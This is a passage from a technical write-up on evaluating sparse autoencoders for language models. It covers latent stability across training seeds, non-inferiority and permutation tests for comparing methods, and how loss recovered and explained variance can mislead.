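Two training runs can produce dictionaries that score nearly the same but have little in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the training seed. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents. ReLU SAEs shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity.

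A figure like 30% depends on what counts as the same latent. Two latents usually count as the same if the cosine similarity between their decoder directions is above 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures of overlap. The first averages each latent's highest similarity to any latent in the other SAE. The second counts the latents whose highest similarity is above 0.7. The third pairs latents one to one, and counts a pair only if the encoder and decoder directions lead to the same pairing and both similarities exceed 0.7. The third count can never be higher than the second, so overlap figures from different papers are hard to compare if they use different measures.

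Gerasimov and colleagues took each latent in one of their 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it leveled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

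The unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. They are active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often refer to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". To compare the two groups fairly, Gerasimov and colleagues turned off four unstable latents for every stable one, which removed roughly the same amount of activity from each group. Turning off the stable latents still reduced explained variance and worsened next-token prediction much more. This helps explain how explained variance can be almost the same for every seed while many individual latents change.

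The directions of the unstable latents are concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable latents, and that part is largely the same for every seed, so the unstable latents aren't random either. Suppose one SAE has the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has $(2,2,-1)/3$, $(2,-1,2)/3$ and $(-1,2,2)/3$. The directions within each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest similarity between directions from different sets is $2/3$, so at a cutoff of 0.7 the two SAEs have no latents in common.

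Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data that had 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 with almost every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs learned roughly the same plane. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to cause instability but, as they acknowledge, not that all the unstable latents in real language models arise this way.

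Stability is therefore worth measuring as a separate property of a method, with its own trade-offs. These results are for SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2.

| Method | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

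At an L0 of about 60, ReLU is by far the most stable but reconstructs the worst, while JumpReLU explains slightly less variance than TopK but has a third as many unstable latents. Comparisons of stability, like comparisons of error, need matched L0. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but almost none at $k = 256$. It also reports that stable latents can be identified fairly well without training many SAEs. Six statistics from a single training run ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

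High autointerp scores can't replace a stability check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents could still get high autointerp scores, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

They also built a more stable SAE by pooling the latents of several training runs, keeping the ones that reappeared most often, and training the result briefly. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary TopK SAE. Autointerp rose from 0.818 to 0.850 and sparse probing with one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, while SCR fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and TPP fell from 0.107 to 0.090, both with 20 latents. Based on the noise that Chanin measured on a GPT-2 SAE, the smallest reliable differences for these four metrics are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.016 and 0.005, so only the autointerp gain and the TPP loss are larger than evaluation noise would explain. Based on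 the noise from the 65,000-latent Gemma SAE, the TPP threshold would be 0.063, and that loss could also be noise.

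## Testing for dominance when scores are noisy

Pareto dominance compares exact scores, but a laboratory that trains each method three times has only estimates. A small true loss on one metric can look like a gain, or vice versa. The claim to test is therefore about the average score each method would reach over very many training runs.

Let $\delta_i$ be B's true average on metric $i$ minus A's, with every metric arranged so that higher is better. B dominates A if $\delta_i \ge 0$ on every metric and $\delta_i > 0$ on at least one. If the methods tie exactly on some metric, no number of training seeds can confirm the first condition, because the estimated difference on that metric will still be negative about half the time.

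Clinical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new drug with an established one. They solve it with a non-inferiority margin, $\varepsilon_i$, which is the largest loss that they agree in advance not to matter. The claim then becomes

$$\delta_i > -\varepsilon_i \ \text{ for every metric } i, \quad\text{and}\quad \delta_j > 0 \ \text{ for at least one metric } j.$$

The null hypothesis is that B is either worse by at least the margin on some metric or better on none. The margin plays the same role as the tolerance in epsilon dominance, except that it applies to true averages instead of observed scores. With a margin of zero, the laboratory would have to show that B is better on every metric.

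### Tests that must all pass

Testing several metrics usually requires a stricter standard on each one, because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The "not worse" half of the claim is an exception. In 1982, Berger proposed a method for judging a product whose quality depends on several parameters, each with its own standard. The method, called an intersection-union test, tests each parameter separately and accepts the product only if all of them pass.

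Requiring B to pass every test needs no correction for the number of tests. Suppose B is truly worse on autointerp by the margin or more. To pass every test, B must pass the autointerp test, which happens at most 5% of the time if that test has a 5% error rate. Adding tests on other metrics cannot raise the chance of a false pass. The same reasoning applies whichever metric B is worse on, and the metrics don't need to be independent.

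By contrast, the "better on at least one" half becomes easier to pass by chance as metrics are added, because a lucky result on any of them is enough. If B and A are equal on three independent metrics and the laboratory tests each at 5%, at least one will look like an improvement $1 - 0.95^3 = 14\%$ of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of metrics, so each test here has an error rate of 1.67%. Holm's method is usually more powerful, but it doesn't help with this claim, because its first step uses the same 1.67% threshold.

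Clinical trials combine non-inferiority and superiority tests. *Biomarker-guided duration of antibiotic treatment in children*, the analysis plan for the BATCH trial, counts the intervention as successful only if it is non-inferior on safety and shortens intravenous treatment. The plan makes no correction for multiple testing because both results are required and each has only one test.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses the same combination to decide whether to release a change. At least one "success" metric must improve significantly, and every "guardrail" metric must be significantly non-inferior. The rule tests each of the $S$ success metrics at $\alpha/S$ and every guardrail at the full $\alpha$. Testing for dominance is the special case where every metric is both a success metric and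 a guardrail.

### Three seeds at one sparsity level

Suppose the laboratory trains A and B with three seeds each at L0 = 50 and scores them on three metrics, with a margin of 0.01 on each. These numbers are invented, but the first row matches the earlier example, where B explains 0.01 more of the variance and the standard deviation between runs is 0.004.

| Metric | B minus A | Standard error | Lower bound | $t$ |
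|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | +0.010 | 0.0033 | +0.0030 | 3.03 |
| Autointerp | −0.005 | 0.004 | −0.0135 | −1.25 |
| Sparse probing | +0.012 | 0.009 | −0.0072 | 1.33 |

Two groups of three runs give four degrees of freedom, so the one-sided 5% critical value of Student's t is 2.13. The lower bound is the difference minus 2.13 standard errors, and B is non-inferior on a metric if the bound is above −0.01. The last column is the difference divided by its standard error, for testing whether B is better.

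B passes the non-inferiority test on explained variance and sparse probing but fails on autointerp, where the lower bound is −0.0135. The data are therefore consistent with a larger loss in autointerp than the laboratory said it could accept, even though an ordinary test would find no significant difference and a researcher might call the two methods "comparable".

B also fails to show an improvement. Its $t$ of 3.03 on explained variance is above the uncorrected critical value of 2.13, but below the value of 3.19 required after correcting for three metrics. If the laboratory had said in advance that it expected an improvement only on explained variance, it would have needed no correction, and B would have passed this part of the test. If it had tested eight metrics instead of three, the critical value would have been 4.31. Adding redundant metrics to a benchmark therefore makes a real improvement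 harder to show.

With eight seeds per method and the same averages and spread, the standard errors would shrink to $\sqrt{3/8} = 0.61$ times their current size. Both parts of the claim would then pass, because the lower bound for autointerp would rise to −0.0093, just inside the margin, and the $t$ for explained variance would be 4.9, well above its corrected critical value of 2.36.

The averages probably won't hold exactly, though. If B's true loss on autointerp is 0.005 and the standard deviation implied by the table is right, eight seeds give only about a 60% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.01. An 80% chance takes about 13 seeds. If there is no true loss, four seeds are enough for 80%.

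A loss can also be statistically significant but smaller than the margin. With 13 seeds and an observed loss of 0.005, the one-sided bounds would be −0.0083 and −0.0017, so B would be worse than A on autointerp, but by less than the laboratory cares about. Spotify's full rule blocks a release if any metric gets significantly worse, even within its margin. That rule makes sense if the margins are loose or somewhat arbitrary. If the laboratory thinks a loss of 0.01 is harmless, it should accept the result and report the loss.

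### The cost of requiring every metric

An intersection-union test needs no correction for false positives, but it has less power, the chance of detecting a method that really meets the conditions. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that if each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of the time.

They correct the power instead. To keep the overall chance of missing a good method to at most $\beta$ with $G$ guardrails, they design each test to miss with probability at most $\beta/(G+1)$, where the extra 1 is for the test of improvement. With three metrics and $\beta = 0.2$, each test needs 95% power instead of 80%. For autointerp in the example, this means about six seeds instead of four if there is no true loss. Positively correlated metrics tend to pass or fail together, so fewer extra seeds are usually needed.

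*A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calculates one adjusted error rate for all the tests to recover some power. This rate depends on the number of metrics, their correlation and the width of the margins. For three uncorrelated metrics with margins about two standard errors wide, it is about 2.5%.

In the running example, a 2.5% rate would lower the critical value for improvement from 3.19 to 2.78, so explained variance would pass. But the non-inferiority tests would also have to use 2.5% instead of 5%, so the lower bound for autointerp would fall to −0.016. This testing approach therefore makes it easier to prove an improvement but harder to rule out a loss. For SAEs, ruling out a loss seems to be the more common difficulty, since new methods often have a clear lead on the metric they were designed for.

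Chen and colleagues' unified method also has a conceptual problem. The non-inferiority margins help determine the error rate for every test, so the choice of margin affects whether a treatment counts as superior. Röhmel and colleagues argued in 2006 that it shouldn't, an objection that Chen and colleagues mention. Röhmel and colleagues proposed testing non-inferiority first, then superiority over all the endpoints together, and finally superiority on each one.

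With a single metric, testing claims in a fixed order can make correction unnecessary. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, explains that a researcher can check whether a lower bound is above the margin and then whether it is also above zero, without correcting for the second check. This doesn't extend to picking the best of several metrics. *Recommendations for designing and analysing multi-arm non-inferiority trials* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration warns about testing both non-inferiority and superiority when a trial has several treatments or endpoints.

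### How often each frontier reaches a point

The tests so far compare SAEs at one L0. A laboratory can extend them to a whole frontier by treating the score at each L0 as a separate metric, but it may prefer to compare the frontiers directly. Suppose it repeats the full sweep with three seeds per method and gets the averages below, which are the same as in the original comparison.

| Run | Error at L0 = 20 | Error at L0 = 50 | Error at L0 = 100 | Hypervolume |
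|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed 1 | 0.296 | 0.224 | 0.160 | 35.92 |
| A, seed 2 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.164 | 35.80 |
| A, seed 3 | 0.304 | 0.220 | 0.156 | 36.28 |
| B, seed 1 | 0.270 | 0.206 | 0.174 | 36.20 |
| B, seed 2 | 0.274 | 0.210 | 0.166 | 36.68 |
| B, seed 3 | 0.266 | 0.214 | 0.170 | 36.32 |

The errors are unexplained variance, and the hypervolumes use the reference point (200, 0.40).

The empirical attainment function gives, for any point $z$ on the plot, the share of seeds whose frontier reaches it. If $F_t$ is the frontier from seed $t$ and there are $T$ seeds, then

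$$a(z) = \frac{1}{T}\,\#\{\,t : \text{some SAE in } F_t \text{ weakly dominates } z\,\}.$$

For example, no run of A has an SAE with at most 50 active latents and an error of at most 0.215, but every run of B does, so the function is 0 for A and 1 for B at (50, 0.215). At (100, 0.165), it is 1 for A and 0 for B. At (100, 0.170), it is 1 for A and 2/3 for B.

If B were better than A in this sense, its attainment function would be at least as high as A's at every point and higher at some point. Here, each method always reaches a point that the other never reaches. This is stronger evidence that the methods are incomparable than a single pair of crossing curves, because curves from one seed could cross by chance.

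Average hypervolume equals the integral of the attainment function $a(z)$ over the area bounded by the reference point, so a point that two of three seeds reach counts two-thirds as much as one that all three reach. Guerreiro and colleagues note that some researchers define hypervolume this way. Plotting the attainment function shows where the seeds disagree, which the average hides.

This function also avoids the easy mistake of pooling the SAEs from all runs into one frontier. Pooling A's nine SAEs would keep only the luckiest one at each L0, with errors of 0.296, 0.216 and 0.156. The pooled hypervolume is 36.72, which exceeds that of each of A's three runs and B's average of 36.4. Pooling would give a method a better frontier just for being run with more seeds.

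### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how often shuffling the method labels produces a difference at least as large as the observed one. If A and B have the same distribution of results, the labels are arbitrary, so every way of dividing the runs into two groups is equally likely.

There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. B's average hypervolume is 0.40 higher than A's. Only one other division, which swaps B's seed 1 (36.20) with A's seed 3 (36.28), gives the group labelled B a larger lead. The one-sided p-value is therefore $2/20 = 0.10$. Counting differences at least as large in A's favour gives a two-sided p-value of 0.20.

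Even if every run of B had beaten every run of A, the two-sided p-value would be $2/20 = 0.10$, so a two-sided permutation test with three seeds per method can never reach 0.05. With four seeds per method, the runs can be divided in 70 ways, so the minimum p-value is $2/70 = 0.029$.

A researcher can apply the same procedure to the attainment functions, using the largest gap between them as the test statistic. In the example, the largest gap is 1. Only the original labeling of the six runs and the one with all labels swapped produce a gap that large, so the p-value is 0.10, the lowest possible. Hypervolume gives a weaker result because A's lead at high L0 cancels much of B's lead at low L0. But a significant gap in the attainment functions shows only that the methods differ, not that either one is better.

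The earlier t-tests could give smaller p-values than a permutation test because they assume that scores follow a normal distribution. For explained variance, a $t$ of 3.03 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, and a permutation test with three seeds per method cannot give a p-value that low. Some of the apparent strength of that result therefore comes from an assumption that three runs are too few to check. Averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens are probably close to normal unless training runs occasionally fail, which does happen.

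Permutation tests instead assume that the two methods' scores have identical distributions under the null hypothesis, so a difference in spread can affect the result even when the averages are equal. To test for non-inferiority, the laboratory adds the margin to each of B's scores and uses a permutation test to check whether the shifted scores are better than A's. *Testing for equivalence* (2018) combines permutation tests with the intersection-union approach.

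### Bootstrap intervals

A p-value doesn't show how large B's lead might be. Researchers often estimate this with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed runs, with replacement, and recalculates the lead each time. The spread of the recalculated leads gives a confidence interval.

A bootstrap should resample seeds, keeping each seed's whole frontier together. Resampling individual SAEs doesn't work for hypervolume, because a duplicate adds no area and a missing SAE leaves a gap. When three SAEs are drawn with replacement from A's original three, all three appear only 22% of the time. The average hypervolume over all possible draws is 31.7, compared with 36.0 for the real frontier. An interval built from these draws would mostly reflect the effect of deleting SAEs from the sweep.

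Resampling seeds gives sensible results when there are enough of them, but three are too few. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs of A with replacement and 27 for B, which makes 729 combinations. The middle 95% of the differences in average hypervolume run from 0.08 to 0.72, so B's lead seems reliable. But an ordinary t interval for the same six hypervolumes runs from −0.17 to 0.97, which includes zero.

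The bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. It measures spread around the average of the three observed runs instead of the true average, which shrinks the standard error to $\sqrt{2/3} = 0.82$ of what it should be. Unlike the t interval, it also does not account for how poorly three runs estimate the spread. Both problems nearly disappear with 20 seeds, but with three, listing every run's hypervolume is more informative than a bootstrap interval.

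### Stochastic dominance and the GSD-front

Scores vary with the training seed and the choice of test datasets, and a method may do well on one benchmark because its datasets happen to suit it. Stochastic dominance compares methods by the whole distribution of their scores over datasets or runs, instead of only the averages.

On a single metric, B first-order stochastically dominates A if, for every threshold, B is at least as likely as A to score above it. Equivalently, every quantile of B's scores is at least as high as the same quantile of A's. Anyone who prefers higher scores would then choose B, whether they care most about typical results or about avoiding bad ones. B can have a higher average without dominating A, for example if A always scores 0.80 and B scores 0.70 in a quarter of cases and 0.85 in the rest.

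Stochastic dominance is a strict condition that one bad result can break. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) extends it to several metrics at once and adds an "almost" version that allows small violations. The paper uses the resulting tests to compare language models.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, use a different relaxation, called generalised stochastic dominance (GSD). They treat the datasets as a random sample $D$ from some larger population, and write $\Phi(B, D)$ for the list of B's scores on all the metrics. B dominates A if

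$$\mathbb{E}\,u(\Phi(B, D)) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,u(\Phi(A, D))$$

for every utility function $u$ that fits what is known about the metrics. Utility has to increase with every metric. Some metrics are also cardinal, which means that the sizes of differences matter. If accuracy is cardinal, going from 0.80 to 0.85 is worth as much as going from 0.90 to 0.95, as long as the other metrics stay the same. For an ordinal metric, such as a speed rating of slow, medium or fast, only the order counts.

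The GSD-front is the set of methods that no other method strictly dominates in this sense. Jansen and colleagues give an example with two classifiers, here called P and Q, and four datasets.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Q | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

P and Q are each more accurate on two datasets, so neither is at least as good as the other on every dataset, and both are on the Pareto front. But if we ignore which dataset produced which result, their results are the same except that Q has a 0.99 where P has a 0.96. Q therefore dominates P, and only Q is on the GSD-front.

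This is reasonable for someone who will use the method on a random new dataset, but not for someone who needs good results on dataset 4 in particular. For example, an SAE researcher looking for latents related to deception shouldn't accept worse results on deception in exchange for better results on French text.

In their theory, the GSD-front is never larger than the Pareto front, and in practice it can be much smaller. Jansen and colleagues compared seven standard classifiers on 80 OpenML datasets, using accuracy, training time and prediction time as metrics and treating only accuracy as cardinal. All seven classifiers were on the Pareto front, but only random forests, decision trees and nearest neighbours were on the GSD-front of the sample.

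They also provide a test for whether a new method belongs on the front. It runs a permutation test against each existing method, with the null hypothesis that the existing method dominates the new one. The new method must pass every one of these tests, so this is another intersection-union test and needs no correction. A second version uses corrected tests to find the largest group of methods in which the new one is undominated.

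With the corrected tests, support vector machines were significantly undominated within a group that included four of the six other classifiers. That result would have held even if the scores on up to seven of the 80 datasets had been replaced with arbitrary ones. In a second experiment, on 62 datasets, the tests did not show that a recently proposed classifier wasn't dominated by any of five established ones.

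Passing means only that the new method, B, may be the best choice for someone, which is much weaker than showing that B dominates A. B could pass and still be worse than A for most purposes.

The method's assumptions also fit SAE benchmarks poorly. The method assumes that the datasets are an independent random sample from the population of interest, but benchmark designers usually choose datasets because they are available and have labels. The check with seven replaced datasets measures how much this might matter, but it doesn't make the sample random. The method also needs a score for every metric on every dataset. For example, the 113 datasets in sae-probes could provide accuracy with one and five latents, but explained variance and autointerp scores don't come from those datasets.

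GSD also adds little for cardinal metrics that can take any value in their range. Because equal improvements must have equal value, the only possible utilities are weighted sums of the metrics. One method then has a higher expected utility for every set of positive weights only if its average is at least as high on every metric and higher on at least one. The earlier tests already check for this ordinary dominance between averages.

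Finally, evaluating on many datasets can't replace training with multiple seeds. With one SAE per method, even a very small p-value from 113 datasets is evidence only about those two SAEs.

### Using the same seeds for both methods

Chanin trained all four Matryoshka variants with seeds 0, 1 and 2. When two methods share a seed, they may start from the same weights and see the training data in the same order. Subtracting A's score from B's for each seed then cancels any noise they share, as with shared evaluation seeds. If the methods' scores have correlation $\rho$, subtracting seed by seed multiplies the standard error of the average difference by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

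However, with three seeds per method, pairing reduces the degrees of freedom from four to two, which raises the one-sided critical value from 2.13 to 2.92. The paired lower bound is tighter only if $2.92\sqrt{1-\rho} < 2.13$, which requires a correlation $\rho$ above 0.47. With eight seeds, the correlation only has to exceed about 0.14.

In the autointerp example, a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the standard error from 0.004 to 0.0025 and raise the lower bound from −0.0135 to −0.0124, which is still outside the margin. In the table of hypervolumes, the correlation between A and B is −0.5, so pairing would make the interval wider. Choosing between the paired and unpaired analyses after seeing which gives the better result would raise the false-positive rate.

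It isn't clear how often a seed that helps one SAE method also helps another. The same initial weights may affect a TopK SAE and a ReLU SAE differently, while two versions of one architecture are more likely to benefit from the same start. Chanin's variance calculation treats the seeds of different variants as unrelated, so it doesn't measure this correlation. Sharing seeds does no harm if the laboratory checks how correlated the methods' scores are in a pilot study before deciding how to analyse the main results.

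A paired permutation test swaps the two methods' labels within each seed instead of shuffling them across all the runs. Three seeds allow only $2^3 = 8$ label assignments, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25. The paired test needs at least six seeds to get below 0.05, while the unpaired test needs at least four per method.

### Seeds or sparsity levels?

Suppose the laboratory can train only 12 SAEs per method. Each SAE in Chanin's Matryoshka experiment took about three hours to train on one H100, so at that rate all 24 would take about 72 hours. For each method, the laboratory could train one seed at each of 12 sparsity levels, 12 seeds at one level, or something in between. The table gives the smallest reliable difference in explained variance at each level, assuming the running example's standard deviation of 0.004 between runs.

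| Sparsity levels | Seeds at each | Each level on its own | With pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 12 | 1 | None | None |

Pooling means estimating one standard deviation from all the levels together. This helps most with two seeds, where the estimate from a single level is very poor. Pooling assumes the spread is about the same at every L0. The laboratory should check this, because the error itself is almost twice as large at 20 active latents as at 100.

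One seed per level gives no direct estimate of the variation between runs. A researcher could estimate it from how far the points fall from fitted smooth curves, but would have to assume that the curves have the right shape.

As long as each SAE is an independent run, the standard error of the average lead over the whole range is $0.004\sqrt{2/12} = 0.0016$ for every row of the table, so using more levels covers the range better without reducing precision. But claims about a particular L0, or about dominance at every L0, require several seeds at each level.

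Using different numbers of seeds at different L0 values can be better still. The number of seeds needed to detect a difference is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so detecting B's lead of 0.03 at L0 = 20 takes about a ninth as many seeds as detecting each of the 0.01 differences at L0 = 50 and 100. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses a similar idea to find the Pareto frontier of a group of language models. It defines a gap for each model that measures how hard it is to tell whether the model belongs on the frontier. Its algorithm removes models from an active set in stages and focuses later comparisons on those that remain, although it still draws their opponents from the full original group.

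A laboratory shouldn't keep adding seeds until a result becomes significant. Each repeat of the test is another chance of a false positive, so repeating an ordinary 5% test would give a false positive rate far above 5%. The laboratory should fix the number of seeds in advance or use a sequential test, which has stricter critical values to allow for the repeats.

Splitting the work into two stages avoids this problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes Pareto Testing, a method by Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues that estimates the frontier on one part of the data and then tests only the settings that seem to be on it. Fewer tests need a smaller correction, which increases power. Karl and colleagues similarly recommend keeping separate data for the final assessment, because scores used to select a model tend to be too optimistic.

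For SAEs, the laboratory could spend a third of its budget on one seed at each of four levels to see roughly where the curves cross. It could then train four new seeds at each of two levels and test only the new runs. Including the first seeds in the test would make the result too optimistic again, since the laboratory chose the levels partly based on their results.

Running more seeds doesn't help when the true loss equals the margin. In the running example, B's true loss at L0 = 100 is 0.01, the same as the margin, so the non-inferiority test would pass 5% of the time with either three seeds or 300. To claim that B is not worse over the whole range, the laboratory would have to justify a larger margin before seeing the results. Otherwise it would have to limit the claim to lower L0 values.

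## Single-number summaries and how they have misled

A higher score may not mean what readers think it means, even when a laboratory has used enough training seeds that it can be confident one method scores higher than another. Loss recovered, explained variance and average autointerp scores have all made dictionaries look better than they were. Combining several metrics into one score or ranking creates further problems.

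### Loss recovered

Suppose a language model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, and rises to 12 when the activation is set to zero. Loss recovered is then $1 - 0.2/10 = 98\%$, which sounds nearly perfect. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) takes a higher score as showing that an SAE "has successfully captured the features most salient to the LLM's predictions".

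The score is high mainly because the baseline is bad. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 = 10.8$. For a model with that vocabulary, a baseline loss of 12 is worse than uniform guessing, so an SAE can recover most of the gap and still make the model's predictions considerably worse.

Scores this close to 100% also make real improvements look small. A second method that scores 98.5% adds 0.15 to the loss instead of 0.20, which is a quarter less. The same two SAEs get quite different scores with other baselines.

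| Added loss | Baseline loss of 12 | Baseline loss of 7 | Baseline loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.15 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 85.0% |

Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs, instead of with zeros, might give a baseline of 7. An SAE with no active latents, which always outputs that average, would then score 50% on the usual scale without representing anything about the input. Zeroing a less important part of the model might give a baseline of 3.

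The baseline can change which SAE ranks higher when a paper averages scores over layers or models. It can't at one layer of one model, because there the score depends only on the added loss. Suppose zeroing raises the loss by 10 at one layer and by 1 at another. Method A adds 0.20 to the loss at the first layer and 0.10 at the second, so it scores 98% and 90%, averaging 94%. Method B adds 0.05 and 0.12, so it scores 99.5% and 88%, averaging 93.75%. A has the higher average even though it adds 0.30 in total and B adds 0.17.

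The best-known example of a misleadingly high score is the 98.2% loss recovered by the 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4's activations. But when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations, GPT-4's loss is about that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues consider this compute comparison more natural. Loss recovered uses zeroing the activations as its baseline, which harms the model so much that even a very poor SAE can score well.

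The two figures can both be right because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the training compute, then an increase from 2.0 to 2.2 would be like cutting the compute to

$$\left(\frac{2.0}{2.2}\right)^{1/0.05} = \left(\frac{2.0}{2.2}\right)^{20} = 15\%$$

of its original value. An increase to 2.15 would be like cutting it to 24%. The half-point difference in loss recovered now looks like a large improvement. (The exponent is only an illustration, and a real curve may level off.)

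Calculating lost compute requires a curve of loss against compute for similar models, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The result also sounds alarming, although a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still be quite capable. The simplest solution is to publish all three losses so that readers can calculate whichever version they prefer. Most papers still use the zeroed baseline, including *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where it is the main check on whether the language model still works.

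Whatever baseline is used, loss recovered can miss changes in the model's predictions because cross-entropy is averaged over tokens. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.50 in one place and 0.25 in another, and inserting the SAE swaps these probabilities. The average loss is unchanged, so loss recovered is 100%, even though both predictions have changed. KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues also measure, would detect the change.

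### Explained variance

Researchers often treat good reconstruction with few active latents as a sign that an SAE has found the right features. They reason that an SAE that uses only a few latents per input should reconstruct badly if their directions are wrong. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), for example, uses L0 and a version of loss recovered to examine whether a change to a language model makes its representations "more disentangled and interpretable".

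In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with coefficients that varied moderately in size. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match the data. To measure recovery, they found each true feature's highest cosine similarity to any latent's direction.

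In the first version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200.

In the second version, some features were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models. Feature probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100.

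| Architecture | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | About 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 71% | 7–9% |

Someone who saw only the explained variance would have called it a four-way tie.

The SAEs mostly recovered the most common features, which explains part of the result. Korznikov and colleagues spread the probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale covering 4.3 powers of ten. The most common fraction $q$ of the features therefore accounts for about

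$$\frac{1 - 10^{-4.3q}}{1 - 10^{-4.3}}$$

of all feature activity. For $q = 0.08$ this is 55%, and for $q = 0.43$ it is 99%. So an SAE can miss more than 90% of the features and still have the correct directions for over half of the activity. It can then reduce the remaining error with latents that mix several features.

It is more surprising that TopK didn't explain more of the variance, given that it had directions for nearly all the activity. The likely reason is that a simple encoder can't reliably tell from only 100 numbers which 20 of 3,200 features are present. The data were unusually crowded, with a fifth as many active features as dimensions, whereas an L0 of 100 on Gemma 2 2B is only about 4% of its 2,304 dimensions. The features also occurred independently, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding correlations would only make recovery harder, but a less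 crowded space might make it easier.

The experiment shows that two SAEs can both explain about 71% of the variance while one recovers 43% of the true features and the other fewer than 10%. It doesn't give a recovery rate for real SAEs or establish that TopK is the best architecture. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage is an artefact of the artificial data, because TopK SAEs with partly random components still scored well on Gemma activations.

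Explained variance may still be useful for comparing methods. Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four architectures on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark with correlated synthetic features. This time they measured recovery by averaging the highest similarities.

| Architecture | Explained variance, $k = 20$ | Recovery, $k = 20$ | Explained variance, $k = 100$ | Recovery, $k = 100$ |
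|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

At $k = 20$, explained variance and recovery rank the architectures identically. At $k = 100$, the rankings differ only in the order of JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are almost tied on both metrics. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as confirming that high explained variance can accompany poor recovery. The absolute scores support this, but ranking the architectures by explained variance at equal $k$ would still have given nearly the right order. Explained variance is a less reliable guide when $k$ differs. TopK at $k = 20$ and BatchTopK at $k = 100$ explain almost the same share of the variance, 0.897 and 0.891, but their recovery scores are 0.644 and 0.489.

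SAEs with the same reconstruction error can also affect the language model differently. Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 small with L0 fixed at 128, TopK SAEs harmed next-token prediction less than other SAEs with the same squared error.

### Words with several meanings

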